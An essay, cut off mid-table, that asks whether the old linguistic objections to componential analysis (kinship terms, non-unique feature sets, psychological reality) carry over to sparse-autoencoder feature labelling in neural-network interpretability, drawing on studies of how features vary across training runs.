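# Do the Objections to Componential Analysis Apply to Feature Labelling in Neural Networks?

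## What are componential analysis and feature labelling?

Componential analysis describes the meanings of a set of words by the features that distinguish them. Linguists and anthropologists practised it mainly from the 1950s to the 1970s. Feature labelling is a much newer practice in interpretability research, the branch of AI research that studies how trained neural networks work internally. Researchers identify recurring patterns in a network's internal numbers and give each a short description in ordinary language, such as "Korean text" or "academic citations".

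Componential analysis and feature labelling both break something too complicated to understand whole into parts, then name the parts. Linguists argued for decades over whether anyone could find such parts objectively, and whether the names explained anything. Very few authors have applied those arguments to neural networks, so most of the comparison has to be inferred from two literatures that developed separately.

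### Four words and two features

The usual illustration takes four English words for human beings. Two questions are enough to tell *man*, *woman*, *boy* and *girl* apart, and linguists write the answers as plus or minus signs in front of a name in capitals:

| | [±MALE] | [±ADULT] |
|---|---|---|
| man | + | + |
| woman | − | + |
| boy | + | − |
| girl | − | − |

Each column is a semantic feature, also called a component. In *Semantic feature*, Gladkova (2009) defines the term as a minimal contrastive element of a word's meaning and adds [+HUMAN] to all four words.

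An analyst finds the columns through proportions. *Man* is to *woman* as *boy* is to *girl*, as *bull* is to *cow*, and as *stallion* is to *mare*. The analyst takes whatever stays constant across the pairs to be a common factor, much as 6 : 10 and 9 : 15 share the ratio 3 : 5. The method is appealing partly because it needs few features. A feature drawn from words for people also works for cattle and horses, and *n* yes-or-no features can separate up to 2ⁿ words. The notation also accounts for some facts about sentences. For example, *that girl is a man* sounds contradictory because *girl* and *man* have opposite signs in both columns.

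A word can leave a feature unspecified. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Word Meaning* analyses *child* as [+human], [±male], [−mature]. It uses "mature" where Gladkova uses "adult", and the four words can't settle which name is better, because they would get the same plus and minus signs either way.

Gladkova notes that features capture only those aspects of a word's meaning that contrast systematically with other words in the set. The formula for *woman* separates it from *man*, *boy* and *girl*, but it is not a full definition because it leaves out everything else that speakers know about the word.

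### From speech sounds to word meanings

Linguists took the idea from phonology, the study of the sound systems of languages. In the 1930s, the Prague school began to describe the phoneme, the unit of sound that distinguishes one word from another, as a bundle of features rather than as indivisible. English /b/ and /p/ are both stops made with the lips, but they differ in [±VOICE], which marks whether the vocal folds vibrate. In the dictionary entry *componential analysis*, Willems credits Roman Jakobson and Louis Hjelmslev with the hypothesis that the same procedures would work for meaning. In 1943, Hjelmslev analysed *ram* as 'sheep' plus 'male' and *ewe* as 'sheep' plus 'female'. In *Re-discovery procedures and the lexicon*, Lipka ranks the feature as perhaps the most influential of the old ideas that linguists of his time had revived.

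An American and a European tradition grew out of this, and Willems warns against treating them as one. Geeraerts (2009) also covers them in separate sections of *Structuralist Semantics*.

The American tradition began among anthropologists who wanted to describe how other peoples classify their relatives. Ward Goodenough published the first such analysis in 1951, on kinship in Truk, in the Pacific. He and Floyd Lounsbury then set out the method at length in 1956, independently of each other. In an encyclopaedia entry that describes the field as of 1964, Goodenough, in *Componential Analysis*, explains it with the English word *uncle*. The analyst starts from a list of the relatives that the word covers: mother's brother, father's brother, mother's sister's husband, and so on. The task is to replace the list with conditions that every relative on it meets and no other relative does. Goodenough's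 conditions are that an uncle is

- male,
- two degrees of genealogical distance away,
- not in the direct line of descent,
- in a senior generation, and
- not connected by marriage except in that senior generation.

We can check each condition by changing it and seeing which word then applies. If the sex is different, the right word is *aunt*, and if the distance is different, it is *great-uncle*. A relative in the direct line is a *grandfather*, one in a junior generation is a *nephew*, and one with a marriage tie in the wrong generation is a *wife's uncle* or *husband's uncle*.

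The features need not correspond to common English words. Goodenough's longest example uses five variables to distinguish twelve kinship terms from Moala, an island in Fiji. Four concern sex and generation. The fifth is whether a certain count along the chain of relatives, mostly of sex differences between kin of the same generation, is even or odd. He noticed this pattern only when he drew the chains as diagrams. Moalans would not need to count, he argued, because an even relative of an even relative is even, and so is an odd relative of an odd one. Anthropologists had tended to explain terminologies of this kind by a division of society into two intermarrying halves, but Moala has no such division.

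In 1963, Jerrold Katz and Jerry Fodor brought features into generative grammar, Noam Chomsky's programme of describing what speakers know about their language. Their stock example was *bachelor*, whose senses they separated with features: an unmarried man, a holder of a first degree, a young knight serving under another, and a young fur seal without a mate. Katz later arranged the features of a word in a tree. His tree for *chase* contains nodes for activity, fast physical movement towards something's location, and the purpose of catching it. On his account, whoever chases a thing also follows it if the tree for *follow* is part of the tree for *chase*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, linguists gave up the approach for three reasons. The trees did not show what a word contributes to the truth of a sentence. They could not express properties of relations, such as the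 fact that if A is B's sibling then B is A's. Finally, philosophers who hold that word meanings have no parts attacked the arguments for giving them any structure.

According to Willems, the American analysts shared the question of which conditions an object must satisfy for a word to apply to it. He adds that they took features to be finite in number and universal. This second description fits Katz and Fodor better than Goodenough, who warned against sorting another people's vocabulary by its English translations. He pointed out that in Truk, the word for "whale" falls under *iik*, along with the words for most of what English speakers call fish.

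European structuralists such as Bernard Pottier, Eugenio Coseriu and Algirdas Greimas asked instead what distinguishes a word from others with related meanings in the same language. Their detailed work followed a 1957 paper by Hjelmslev. One such analysis covers German nouns for sound. *Hall* and *Widerhall* differ only in the feature [±ECHOING], while the general word *Schall* is marked zero for most features because it neither requires nor excludes them. These features describe the German set and need not fit any other language. Coseriu firmly rejected the idea of a universal stock of features. Willems judges that the attempts to merge the two traditions failed.

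The distinction matters for neural networks because a short description of a model feature usually follows the American pattern. It describes when the feature is active, but not how it contrasts with the other features.

### Activations and superposition

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. It converts each token into a list of numbers and passes the list through a series of layers, each of which computes a new list from the old one. The list for one token at one layer is an activation, and each position in the list is a neuron.

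Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages that browsers send to fetch web pages) and Korean text. In an older network that recognises images, one neuron responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

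The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. Each combination is a direction in the space of possible activations. A model feature is such a direction, or the unit that detects it, when researchers treat it as one thing that the network represents.

For example, suppose a layer has two neurons and the network has to represent three features. It can assign them three directions 120 degrees apart, (1, 0), (−½, √3/2) and (−½, −√3/2). When only the first feature is present, the activation is (1, 0). Projecting this onto the three directions gives 1, −½ and −½, and setting the negative values to zero recovers the features exactly. When all three are present in equal strength, the directions add up to (0, 0) and the information is lost. The scheme therefore depends on sparsity,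 meaning that the features must seldom occur together. Each neuron looks polysemantic when inspected alone.

Neurons can also become polysemantic without superposition. Bricken and colleagues tried to prevent superposition by training networks in which very few neurons could be active at once, but the neurons were still hard to interpret. They explain why with an example of one on-off neuron and four equally common situations, A to D, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model can predict the token with certainty a quarter of the time and otherwise splits its probability evenly among three tokens, for an average error of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the error drops to ln 2, about 0.69. Training reduces the error, so it favours the neuron that fires for two situations.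 The team therefore stopped trying to change the network and looked for a way to decompose its activations after training.

### The sparse autoencoder

The tool they chose is a sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a small second network that learns to rebuild the activations of the first from a few active features. Its first half, the encoder, takes an activation *x* and computes how active each feature *i* is:

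$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big)_i$$

Here $W_e$ is a table of learned weights, $b_d$ and $b_e$ are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The decoder then adds the features back together, each in proportion to its activity:

$$\hat{x} = b_d + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Each $d_i$ is the direction of one feature, scaled to length one. The full set of directions is the SAE's dictionary. Training adjusts all the weights, offsets and directions so as to make the following quantity small on average:

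$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

The first term is the reconstruction loss, which grows as the rebuilt activation differs more from the original. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total activity of the features. The researcher sets λ to control how much accuracy to give up for fewer active features.

The penalty is needed because, when a dictionary has more directions than the layer has neurons, the same activation can be written as a sum in infinitely many ways, and accuracy alone does not determine which to use. The penalty favours sums with few active features. These formulas contain no English words and no judgements about what a feature means.

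Bricken and colleagues applied this to a layer of 512 neurons, with 8 billion activations as training data. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. The one they studied most closely had 4,096 features, or eight per neuron.

### Probes and labels

With a probe, the researcher picks a concept first and then finds a direction for it. If the concept is whether a sentence is about the past or the future, the researcher collects examples of both kinds and records the network's activations *x* on each. A simple classifier then learns weights *w* and an offset *b* such that *w · x + b* is positive for one kind and negative for the other. The weights *w* form the direction, which is named after the concept the researcher chose before training.

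The features of an SAE are numbered but not named. To name one, a researcher gathers the passages of text on which it is most active and looks for what they have in common. Because a dictionary can hold many thousands of features, researchers usually have another language model, the explainer, read the passages and write a label, which is a short description in ordinary language. A further model, the scorer, can test how well the label predicts the feature's activity on other text. Bricken and colleagues also want an account of how the feature affects later layers and the output, and they want that account to agree with the description of what activates the feature.

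### Words and internal states

The two practices differ most in what they analyse. Componential analysis breaks down the meanings of words, based on how speakers use and judge them. SAEs and probes break down the internal states of a network. Researchers can't record [+MALE] in a speaker's head, but with access to a network they can compute a feature's activity on a given sentence, or change that activity and see how the output changes.

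A unit can therefore be separated from its name, a consequence that neither literature spells out. If we remove the word "male" from [±MALE], only a division of some words into two groups remains, whereas a model feature without its label still has the direction $d_i$, with the same effects as before. So a wrong label does less harm to interpretability than a wrong feature did to componential analysis, at least as long as people go back to the direction and do not rely on the label alone.

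None of this means that a model feature is a natural part of the network. Bricken and colleagues ask whether models are in some deep sense composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact, but they decline to answer. They add that similar features turn up in different models, which suggests to them that features have some existence beyond a single network.

Model features also differ from the features linguists assign to words. A linguist's feature is a column in a table that compares a small set of contrasting words. A model feature that is active on HTTP requests picks out a kind of text, and it would not be a column in any such table. Linguists also try to use as few features as they need to tell the words apart, whereas a sparse autoencoder has a very large number of features, only a few of which are active at a time.

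### Five shortcomings

The list of objections now in circulation is usually attributed to Bussmann, Kazzazi and Trauth's *componential analysis*, an entry in a 1996 dictionary of linguistics. The list has five items, and textbook cases illustrate each one.

1. The discovery procedures for features are not clearly objectifiable. A discovery procedure is a set of steps meant to lead from data to the right analysis without the analyst's judgement.
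2. Features describe only part of the vocabulary. Words for relatives and furniture suit the method. Colour words do not: to separate *red* from *yellow* an analyst has little to offer beyond [±RED] and [±YELLOW], which merely repeat the words.
3. Linguists have to express the features in language again. The language or notation in which they describe meanings is the metalanguage, and in [+MALE] it consists of an English adjective in capitals.
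4. The features lack clear definitions. Observation can settle whether a sound is [+VOICE]. It cannot settle whether a chair that stands on one continuous metal runner is [+WITH LEGS].
5. The method is narrow and mechanical. Pluses and minuses cope badly with relations, such as who gives and who receives in *buy* and *sell*.

Linguists had other complaints. The entry's references include Charles Fillmore's 1975 paper on alternatives to "checklist" theories of meaning. Willems traces prototype semantics, which describes a category by its typical members, partly to criticism of the American tradition on this ground.

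### Three senses of "objective"

The word "objectifiable" in the first item covers three requirements. The first is explicitness, meaning that a clerk or a computer could carry out the steps without using judgement. Goddard (2009), in *Componential analysis*, has this in mind when he defines the method, in its broadest sense, as any attempt to formalise and standardise procedures for analysing word meanings.

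Uniqueness requires that repeating the steps give the same result. Goodenough conceded that an analyst can often build several models of one set of kinship terms by choosing different variables, and even *man*, *woman*, *boy* and *girl* allow more than one pair of features. He was somewhat reassured that the models mostly agree on the broadest divisions and differ on the finer ones.

An analysis is valid if its result is what the speaker, or the network, uses. Goodenough treated it as a further question whether a given model is the one from which the people concerned get their "feel" of how things work. Anthropologists were already debating this question in the early 1960s under the name of psychological reality, and Goddard says that componential analysis often aspires to psychological reality. The same concern shaped the design of the sparse autoencoder. Bricken and colleagues decided against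 stronger mathematical methods partly because these might recover features from the activations that the network itself cannot recover.

A method can meet the first two demands and fail the third. One such method puts the four words in alphabetical order and numbers them in binary: *boy* 00, *girl* 01, *man* 10, *woman* 11. It needs no judgement and always gives the same answer. By luck, this is also the textbook answer, since the first digit marks adults and the second marks females. But the method gives *colt*, *filly*, *mare* and *stallion* the same four numbers, in that order, and the second digit no longer marks females, because it groups the colt with the mare and the filly with the stallion.

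## Did componential analysis have an objective way to find its features?

Componential analysts did have a procedure. In 1960 the anthropologists Anthony Wallace and John Atkins set it out as five steps, which they drew from the papers that Goodenough and Lounsbury had published in 1956. According to Boster, in *Categories and Cognitive Anthropology*, the analyst has to

1. record a complete set of terms, or a defined part of one,
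2. define each term by the kinds of relative it covers,
3. identify two or more dimensions whose values the terms signify,
4. define each term by its values on those dimensions, and
5. state the structure of the whole set.

The second step mentions relatives because anthropologists worked mostly on kinship. Goodenough explained in his encyclopaedia entry that kinship was one of the few domains where anthropologists could readily supply the data, since they already had a notation for it. Kin-type notation combines abbreviations for close relatives, so MoBr is a mother's brother and FaFaSi is a father's father's sister. The abbreviations stand for English kinship words, which mattered later when critics called the method circular.

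### Fifteen English words for relatives

Wallace and Atkins applied the steps to fifteen English words for blood relatives. Horsten reproduces their working in *Kinship Terminology As A Deictic System*, a doctoral thesis on a century of kinship studies. In the second step, they wrote *grandson* as SoSo and DaSo, and *uncle* as FaBr, MoBr, FaFaBr, MoFaBr and so on. In the third step, they chose three dimensions: sex, generation and what they call lineality. Lineal relatives are the ancestors and descendants of ego, the person from whom the analyst counts. Co-lineal relatives, such as brothers, uncles and nephews, are not lineal, but either their ancestors include all of ego's or ego's ancestors include all of theirs. All other blood relatives are ab-lineal.

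The last two steps give the following table, in which sex separates the two words of each pair:

| Generation | Lineal | Co-lineal | Ab-lineal |
|---|---|---|---|
| two above ego | grandfather, grandmother | uncle, aunt | cousin |
| one above | father, mother | uncle, aunt | cousin |
| ego's own | (ego) | brother, sister | cousin |
| one below | son, daughter | nephew, niece | cousin |
| two below | grandson, granddaughter | nephew, niece | cousin |

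Once the analyst has the list and the dimensions, filling in the table is clerical work. Choosing them takes judgement.

The choice of list already affects the result. Wallace and Atkins left out relatives by marriage for simplicity, so their analysis of *uncle* needs no condition about marriage. Goodenough needed one because his list included the mother's sister's husband. Wallace and Atkins also list a grandfather's brother as an uncle, while Goodenough lists him as a great-uncle.

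Goodenough's check of varying one condition at a time depends on the list too. If we move the uncle one generation further up, the word for him changes in Goodenough's data but stays the same in Wallace and Atkins's. We can use the check to find out whether a condition fits the list, but not to choose which list to start from.

Analysts also have to decide when one word is really two. Lounsbury wanted to define every term by a single bundle of values, with no "or" in the definition. He treated a term that could not be defined this way as two words that sound alike. Wallace and Atkins thought this a poor test, and the word *uncle* in their own analysis fails it because it occupies two cells of the table.

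For the third step, which produces the features, Goodenough recommended looking for what the things covered by a term have in common and contrasting them with the things covered by other terms. He considered the contrast crucial. For example, the differences between a dog and a mackerel also separate a cat from a pickerel, which suggests that *dog* and *cat* belong to one domain and the two fish to another. Such comparisons show analysts where to look for features, but analysts may still find none, as happened to Goodenough at first with the Moala terms.

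A. Kimball Romney and Roy D'Andrade came closer to replacing judgement with rules. In 1964 they proposed writing each relative as a path. A mother's brother is a+f0m, which leads from a person of either sex (a) up to a female parent (+f) and across to a male sibling (0m). A father's brother is a+m0m. One rule merges paths that differ only in a sex marker at the same position, so these two become a+a0m. Another rule puts optional links in parentheses, so the expression for *uncle* becomes a+a(+a)0m, which also covers a grandfather's brother. The expression for *aunt* is the same except that it ends in f, and the analyst extracts that difference as a feature for sex. *Nephew* and *niece* reverse the path, and the analyst extracts that difference as a feature for seniority.

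A computer could do all this. At the end, the fifteen words have shrunk to five expressions, one each for

- grandparents and grandchildren,
- parents and children,
- brothers and sisters,
- uncles, aunts, nephews and nieces, and
- cousins.

But someone still has to arrange the five, and Horsten shows three ways of doing so. One follows the sociologist Talcott Parsons in separating the nuclear family from everyone else. Another is Wallace and Atkins's lineality. Romney and D'Andrade preferred a division into direct and collateral relatives, with brothers and sisters on the direct side:

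| Generations apart | Direct | Collateral |
|---|---|---|
| two | grandfather, grandmother; grandson, granddaughter | |
| one | father, mother; son, daughter | uncle, aunt; nephew, niece |
| none | brother, sister | cousin |

So the method became only partly explicit. Romney and D'Andrade's rules produce sex and seniority, but the features on which the rival analyses disagree come from the arranging step, which had no rule.

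### How many analyses fit the same words?

Robbins Burling, an anthropologist at the University of Michigan, pursued this problem in a 1964 paper that asked whether componential analysis was "God's Truth or Hocus-Pocus". Some anthropologists had noticed that alternative solutions were possible, but to Burling's knowledge, none had considered how many there were. The method requires only that every term differ from every other in at least one component.

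We can see the difficulty in *man*, *woman*, *boy* and *girl*. There are seven ways to split four words into two groups. Four of them set one word apart from the other three, and the remaining three are even:

| Split | Usual feature |
|---|---|
| man, boy / woman, girl | [±MALE] |
| man, woman / boy, girl | [±ADULT] |
| man, girl / woman, boy | none |

Any two of the even splits separate all four words. The formalism therefore allows an analyst to keep [±MALE] but replace [±ADULT] with the nameless split.

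The proportions that made the method attractive don't rule out the nameless split either, which groups *man* with *girl* and *woman* with *boy*. Going from *man* to *woman* changes both the sex value and the nameless value, and so does going from *boy* to *girl*. The nameless split also applies to horses, grouping *stallion* with *filly* and *mare* with *colt*.

A feature that groups *man* with *girl* and *woman* with *boy* can be described simply, because *man* and *girl* have an even number of minus signs in the usual table and *woman* and *boy* have an odd number. We might want to reject it because nobody would think of people that way. But Goodenough's fifth variable for Moala is of the same type, since it depends on whether a count that includes sex differences is even or odd. An analyst who rejected the first feature for its strange form would also have to reject Goodenough's variable.

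The number of possibilities grows quickly. With three features, none of them superfluous, there are sixteen more ways to separate the four words. One of these combines [±ADULT] with a feature that only *man* has and another that only *boy* has. Eight words need at least three yes-or-no features, and 840 different sets of three can separate them. For sixteen words and four features, the number is above 54 billion. Boster regards Harold Conklin's 1962 analysis of the pronouns of Hanunóo, a language of the Philippines, as the most perfect example of the method. Conklin separated eight pronouns by whether they include the speaker, whether they include the hearer and whether the group is minimal. But in purely formal terms, 839 other sets of three features separate them equally well.

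These figures are only for a simple case. Horsten reports that Burling pointed to several complications that make the number of possibilities practically infinite: words that sound alike, combinations of features for which there is no word, features with more than two values, features that run in parallel, and redundant features.

Burling concluded from this that an analysis can correctly predict which word people will use even if they reach the word by a different route. He thought analysts should give up the "illusory goal" of finding out how people construe their world and settle for rules that predict the use of terms, which also provide a check on whether the data are complete.

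Dell Hymes replied that the total number of possible solutions matters only if an analyst is equally likely to arrive at each one. An analysis depends on the questions that members of the culture ask when they sort things. The analyst must first discover these questions, which rules out most of the logical possibilities. Burling accepted this clarification in his reply.

This is a fair reply to the large numbers, and it would remove the split between *man* and *girl* if English speakers never sort people that way. But it relies on information that the five steps don't supply. Anyone who knows which questions speakers ask already knows most of what the analysis was supposed to find. Hymes tried to separate the sorting from the features by saying that the sorting was "cognitively empty" until the analyst assigned features to it. Horsten doubts this, because people presumably recognise how a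 set is organised partly by using its members' features.

Charles Frake, who had argued in 1962 that ethnographers should define objects according to the conceptual system of the people they study, also replied. Horsten counts him among those who wanted to test analyses against behaviour. Burling answered that his predictive rules already covered behaviour in a wide sense, including the use of terms, and that cognition could not be inferred from behaviour. He called the attempt to find out what is inside people from language alone "the Whorfian fallacy", after Benjamin Lee Whorf, who held that each language embodies a particular view of the world. Eugene Hammel, who agreed with Burling, wrote that he shared Frake's suspicion that God's truth *is* hocus-pocus.

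Wallace disagreed. He thought an analysis was pointless if it did not capture what the terms meant to the people who used them. He relied on a distinction he and Atkins had drawn in 1960. An analysis has structural reality if it predicts how people use the terms, and psychological reality if it also contains the criteria by which they choose them. Wallace conceded that no procedure would yield a single solution, but he believed further tests could show whether a given solution was psychologically real.

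By this point hardly anyone was defending uniqueness. Goodenough's own practice was no exception. When he analysed English kinship terms in 1965 with himself as informant, he considered two models of the nuclear family. One gives generation three values: senior, ego's own and junior. The other uses lineality to single out *brother* and *sister*, after which generation needs only two. He found that he could think in either model, and concluded that both were cognitively valid. (Sparse autoencoders have a related problem, since two training runs that start from different random numbers can end with different features.)

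### Sibling terms in 245 societies

A comparison of languages gave some indirect support to Hymes's point that some solutions are much more likely than others. In 1967 Sara Nerlove and Romney looked at words for brothers and sisters. They distinguished eight types of sibling by the sex of the speaker, the sex of the sibling and whether the sibling is older or younger. A language can give each type its own word, use one word for all eight, or group them in any other way, which makes 4,140 conceivable systems.

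Boster reports that Nerlove and Romney found only 12 regular types of sibling terminology in a sample of 245 societies, plus a handful of exceptions. The English system, which distinguishes siblings only by their sex, occurs in about a tenth of societies. Awajún, spoken in Peru, has one word for a man's brother (*yatsu*), another for a woman's sister (*kai*), and a third for any sibling of the opposite sex (*uma*). Systems whose categories depend primarily on the speaker's sex don't occur, and categories that need an "or" in their definition are rare.

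The figure of 4,140 is the number of ways a language could group siblings. Burling was concerned with a different number, that of the analyses that fit a grouping we already have. An analyst who knows that a language has *yatsu*, *kai* and *uma* still has to choose features for them.

The study does give a reason to prefer some features. If human languages use a small part of the available space, an analyst can start with the distinctions that recur in many of them. This helps less than we might hope with the nameless split that groups *man* with *girl*, because the Awajún system depends on whether two people are of the same sex. That distinction also depends on whether two signs agree, as they do in *man* and in *girl*. Languages evidently use distinctions of this form, at least between relatives, so the objection to the nameless split has to rest on evidence about English speakers.

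### Asking speakers

Romney and D'Andrade reported such evidence in 1964. They assumed that a word's features make up its meaning for the speaker, so words that share more features should seem more alike. They then compared their analysis with Wallace and Atkins's.

Their main test used triads. They gave 116 high school students all 56 possible sets of three from eight kinship terms for male relatives. For each set, the students had to pick the term that differed most from the other two.

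The analyses can be tested against each other where they disagree about how far apart two terms are. Wallace and Atkins put *grandfather* one generation from *father* and four from *grandson*. For Romney and D'Andrade, *grandfather* and *grandson* are both direct and both two generations from ego, and differ only in seniority. The students' judgements fit Romney and D'Andrade's analysis better. Given *grandfather*, *father* and *grandson*, they tended to pick *father* as the odd one out. Romney and D'Andrade also used multidimensional scaling, which places words as points in space so that similar words lie close together. The three dimensions they obtained matched the reciprocity, generational distance and lineality of their model.

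If we just count features, though, their model doesn't predict this choice. *Grandfather* differs from *grandson* only in seniority and from *father* only in generational distance, so it should seem equally similar to both. The result follows only if seniority matters less to people than distance, and the table of features doesn't include such weights.

Boster raises a more serious difficulty. If the terms are *my grandfather*, *my father* and *my grandson*, most people will choose *my grandson* as the most different, which is what Wallace and Atkins's analysis predicts. Boster attributes this to *my*, which he says draws attention away from the relationship and towards particular people. A grandfather and a father are both mature men, and a grandson is usually a boy. He gives no figures for the reworded test, but the effect is easy to believe. If he is right, the original result reflects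 how people compare relationships in the abstract and does not identify the one set of features behind their use of the words.

Two further tests in the 1964 paper gave mixed results. When people listed all the relatives they could think of, they tended to recall the terms in pairs. Romney and D'Andrade also used the semantic differential, in which people rate words on scales between opposites, but found too many unexplained discrepancies to draw a firm conclusion. Samuel Fillenbaum and Amnon Rapoport in 1971 and Nerlove and Michael Burton in 1972 used other techniques and found that Romney and D'Andrade's analysis fitted well. P. J. Pelto was more sceptical, noting in 1966 that if reciprocity were basic, people should recall *grandfather* and *grandson* about equally readily, and Romney and D'Andrade's own data showed that they didn't. He suspected that Americans don't all have the same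 kinship system in their heads and may have several, which differ by age or sex.

In 1974 Nogle showed informants kinship terms that he had already sorted into groups and asked them what the groups were based on. All of them mentioned sex, generation, seniority, and whether a relative belonged to the nuclear family. An analyst trying to use as few features as possible would not include both generation and seniority, because one largely implies the other, but the informants used both. When they worked out how two people were related, they traced a chain of relatives from one to the other and didn't use features at all.

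Research on children supports the same conclusion. Haviland and Clark found in 1974 that a young child may define a brother as a boy. Older children realise that there must be more than one child in a family for it to include a brother, and they understand only later that being a brother requires having a brother or sister. The feature [+MALE] fits the first definition, but neither of the rival analyses contains features that would account for the later ones.

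I think these results moderately support individual features but weaken the case for whole analyses. Sex and generation appear in every analysis and in what Nogle's informants said, so it is reasonable to think that speakers use them. The evidence is much weaker for any particular way of combining features, or for the idea that people find the right word by looking up a combination. Horsten concludes that the search for one psychologically real model of English kinship was inconclusive.

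According to Boster, anthropologists soon stopped doing componential analysis and began to build their models directly from judgements of similarity. That made the models easier to produce, but anthropologists no longer derived an analysis from one kind of data and tested it on another.

### Discovery and evaluation

Noam Chomsky had objected to the demand for a discovery procedure several years before Burling's paper. In *Syntactic Structures* (1957), he contrasted such a procedure with two weaker ones. A decision procedure determines whether a proposed grammar is the best one for a given body of recorded speech. An evaluation procedure only determines which of two proposed grammars is better.

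Chomsky thought it unreasonable to ask for more than an evaluation procedure, and he added that few sciences could offer even that. On this view, linguists may arrive at a grammar by guessing, relying on experience or following partial hints about method, as long as they can then compare it with rival grammars.

Chomsky was writing about grammars, but his argument also applies to word meanings. If it is right, the lack of a rule for the third step is not a serious problem for componential analysis, and Goodenough was entitled to find his Moala variable by drawing diagrams and looking at them.

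Burling's objection still applies, however, because an evaluation procedure needs some measure of what makes one analysis better than another. The obvious measure is simplicity. Preferring two features to three eliminates the sixteen longer analyses of *man*, *woman*, *boy* and *girl*, but the remaining three are equally simple, and one of them lacks [±ADULT] and another lacks [±MALE].

In 1965 Goodenough used a better measure, which was the modifiers a word accepts. *Father*, *son* and *brother* combine with *step-* and *-in-law*. *Uncle*, *nephew* and *grandfather* combine with *great*. *Cousin* combines with *second* and *once removed*. This is evidence about English that anyone can check, and it doesn't depend on how an analyst has defined the terms. It groups brothers with parents, whereas Wallace and Atkins group them with uncles. It also groups grandfathers with uncles, which Romney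 and D'Andrade keep apart. It supports the arrangement based on the nuclear family.

So the modifiers support one analysis, the triad test supports another, and the triad test with *my* supports a third. Romney and D'Andrade had allowed for something like this when they wrote that a system may have no single best solution, and that some analyses are probably more useful for some purposes than for others.

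## Does a sparse autoencoder find its features objectively?

Componential analysts had rules for almost every step except producing the features, which a sparse autoencoder automates. The researcher specifies a training loss, and a computer adjusts the feature directions to reduce it, without anyone reading text or relying on intuitions about meaning. If "objective" means explicit, this procedure is about as objective as a procedure can be.

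### What people still choose

A researcher still has to choose which layer to study, how many features to allow, how many of them can be active at once, what function enforces that limit and which text to feed in, and each choice changes the dictionary that the sparse autoencoder learns.

The SAE described earlier applies ReLU and penalises total activity. Many later ones use TopK, which drops the penalty, keeps the *k* largest activities for each token and sets the others to zero. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, compared the two on one layer of GPT-2, a small, much-studied language model, with about sixty features active per token. TopK accounted for 89.2% of the variance in the activations and the ReLU version for 83.3%. But about 10% of the TopK features almost never reappeared when the team repeated the training, compared with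 0.3% of the ReLU features. Researchers can't use the loss to decide whether explaining more variance matters more than finding repeatable features, because choosing between ReLU and TopK also means choosing the loss.

How many features recur across runs also depends on *k*. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained three SAEs for each of three values of *k* on Pythia-70M, a small open model. About 64% of the features in one run had a match in both of the others when *k* was 64, compared with 56% when *k* was 128 and 3% when *k* was 256. Many features at *k* = 256 hardly ever fired, but even among the rest, only about 16% were stable.

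The features also depend on how much text the SAE is trained on. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on samples of various sizes and compared them with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. For Google's Gemma-2-2B, 2% of the features closely matched one in the reference after 5 million tokens, and 29% after 50 million. Reconstruction was already close to the reference in both cases, so a researcher who looked only at the loss would have stopped training long before the features settled.

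The sampling method also affected the results. Random samples gave better reconstruction, but labels usually scored higher for features from samples built by repeatedly adding the activation farthest from those already chosen. The choice of word list had a similar effect in kinship studies.

### The same settings, run twice

Even if we fix all of this, training still starts from random numbers, which depend on a setting called the seed. A procedure that meets the demand for uniqueness should give the same features whatever the seed.

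Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this. The features of an SAE come in no particular order, so they first had to match the features of one run to those of the other. They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 if the directions coincide and 0 if they are at right angles. An algorithm then found the one-to-one pairing with the highest average similarity. They did this separately for the encoder weights, which detect each feature, and the decoder directions, which rebuild the activation. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in each.

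Two SAEs with 32,768 features each, trained on Pythia-160M with the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, shared only 42% of their features. For Llama 3 8B, a larger model from Meta, and SAEs with 131,000 features, the figure was 30%. Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia-160M to see whether the missing features would eventually turn up. With nine runs, about 35% of the features in any one of them still had no match in the other eight. That share fell slowly with each extra run, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero.

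Two features are unlikely to reach a cosine of 0.7 (an angle of about 46 degrees) by chance, because random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are almost always close to a right angle. Lim and colleagues checked this by rotating one dictionary at random, after which no pair reached 0.7. They also found that matched features fire on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90 for the two smaller values of *k*.

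Some of the unmatched features are interpretable. One has the label "Abbreviated country name in United States Supreme Court case citations", which scored 0.865 out of 1 when a language model used it to predict where the feature fires. Its assigned partner in the other run responds to characters inside longer words, and the two are nearly at right angles. Someone who trained only the second SAE might never have learned of the first feature. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition" and not a complete list of what the model uses.

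### Ninety-six runs on GPT-2

To measure how reproducible each feature is, Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 features each and checked how often a feature from one run had a match in the other 95. The average match rate was about 0.75, but few features were close to it. About 52% were what the team calls stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the runs. About 10% were unstable, reappearing in 5% of the runs or fewer.

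It is tempting to read 30% and 75% as a dispute, or as progress. They do measure nearly the same thing, since the average reappearance rate is also the share of features that we should expect to find again in one other run. But almost everything else differs:

| | Paulo and Belrose | Gerasimov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Llama 3 8B | GPT-2 |
| Source of activations | feed-forward part of a layer | running total that all layers add to |
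| Features per dictionary | 131,000 | 16,384 |
| Requirement for a match | same partner and cosine of at least 0.7 in both encoder and decoder | cosine of at least 0.7 with any decoder direction |
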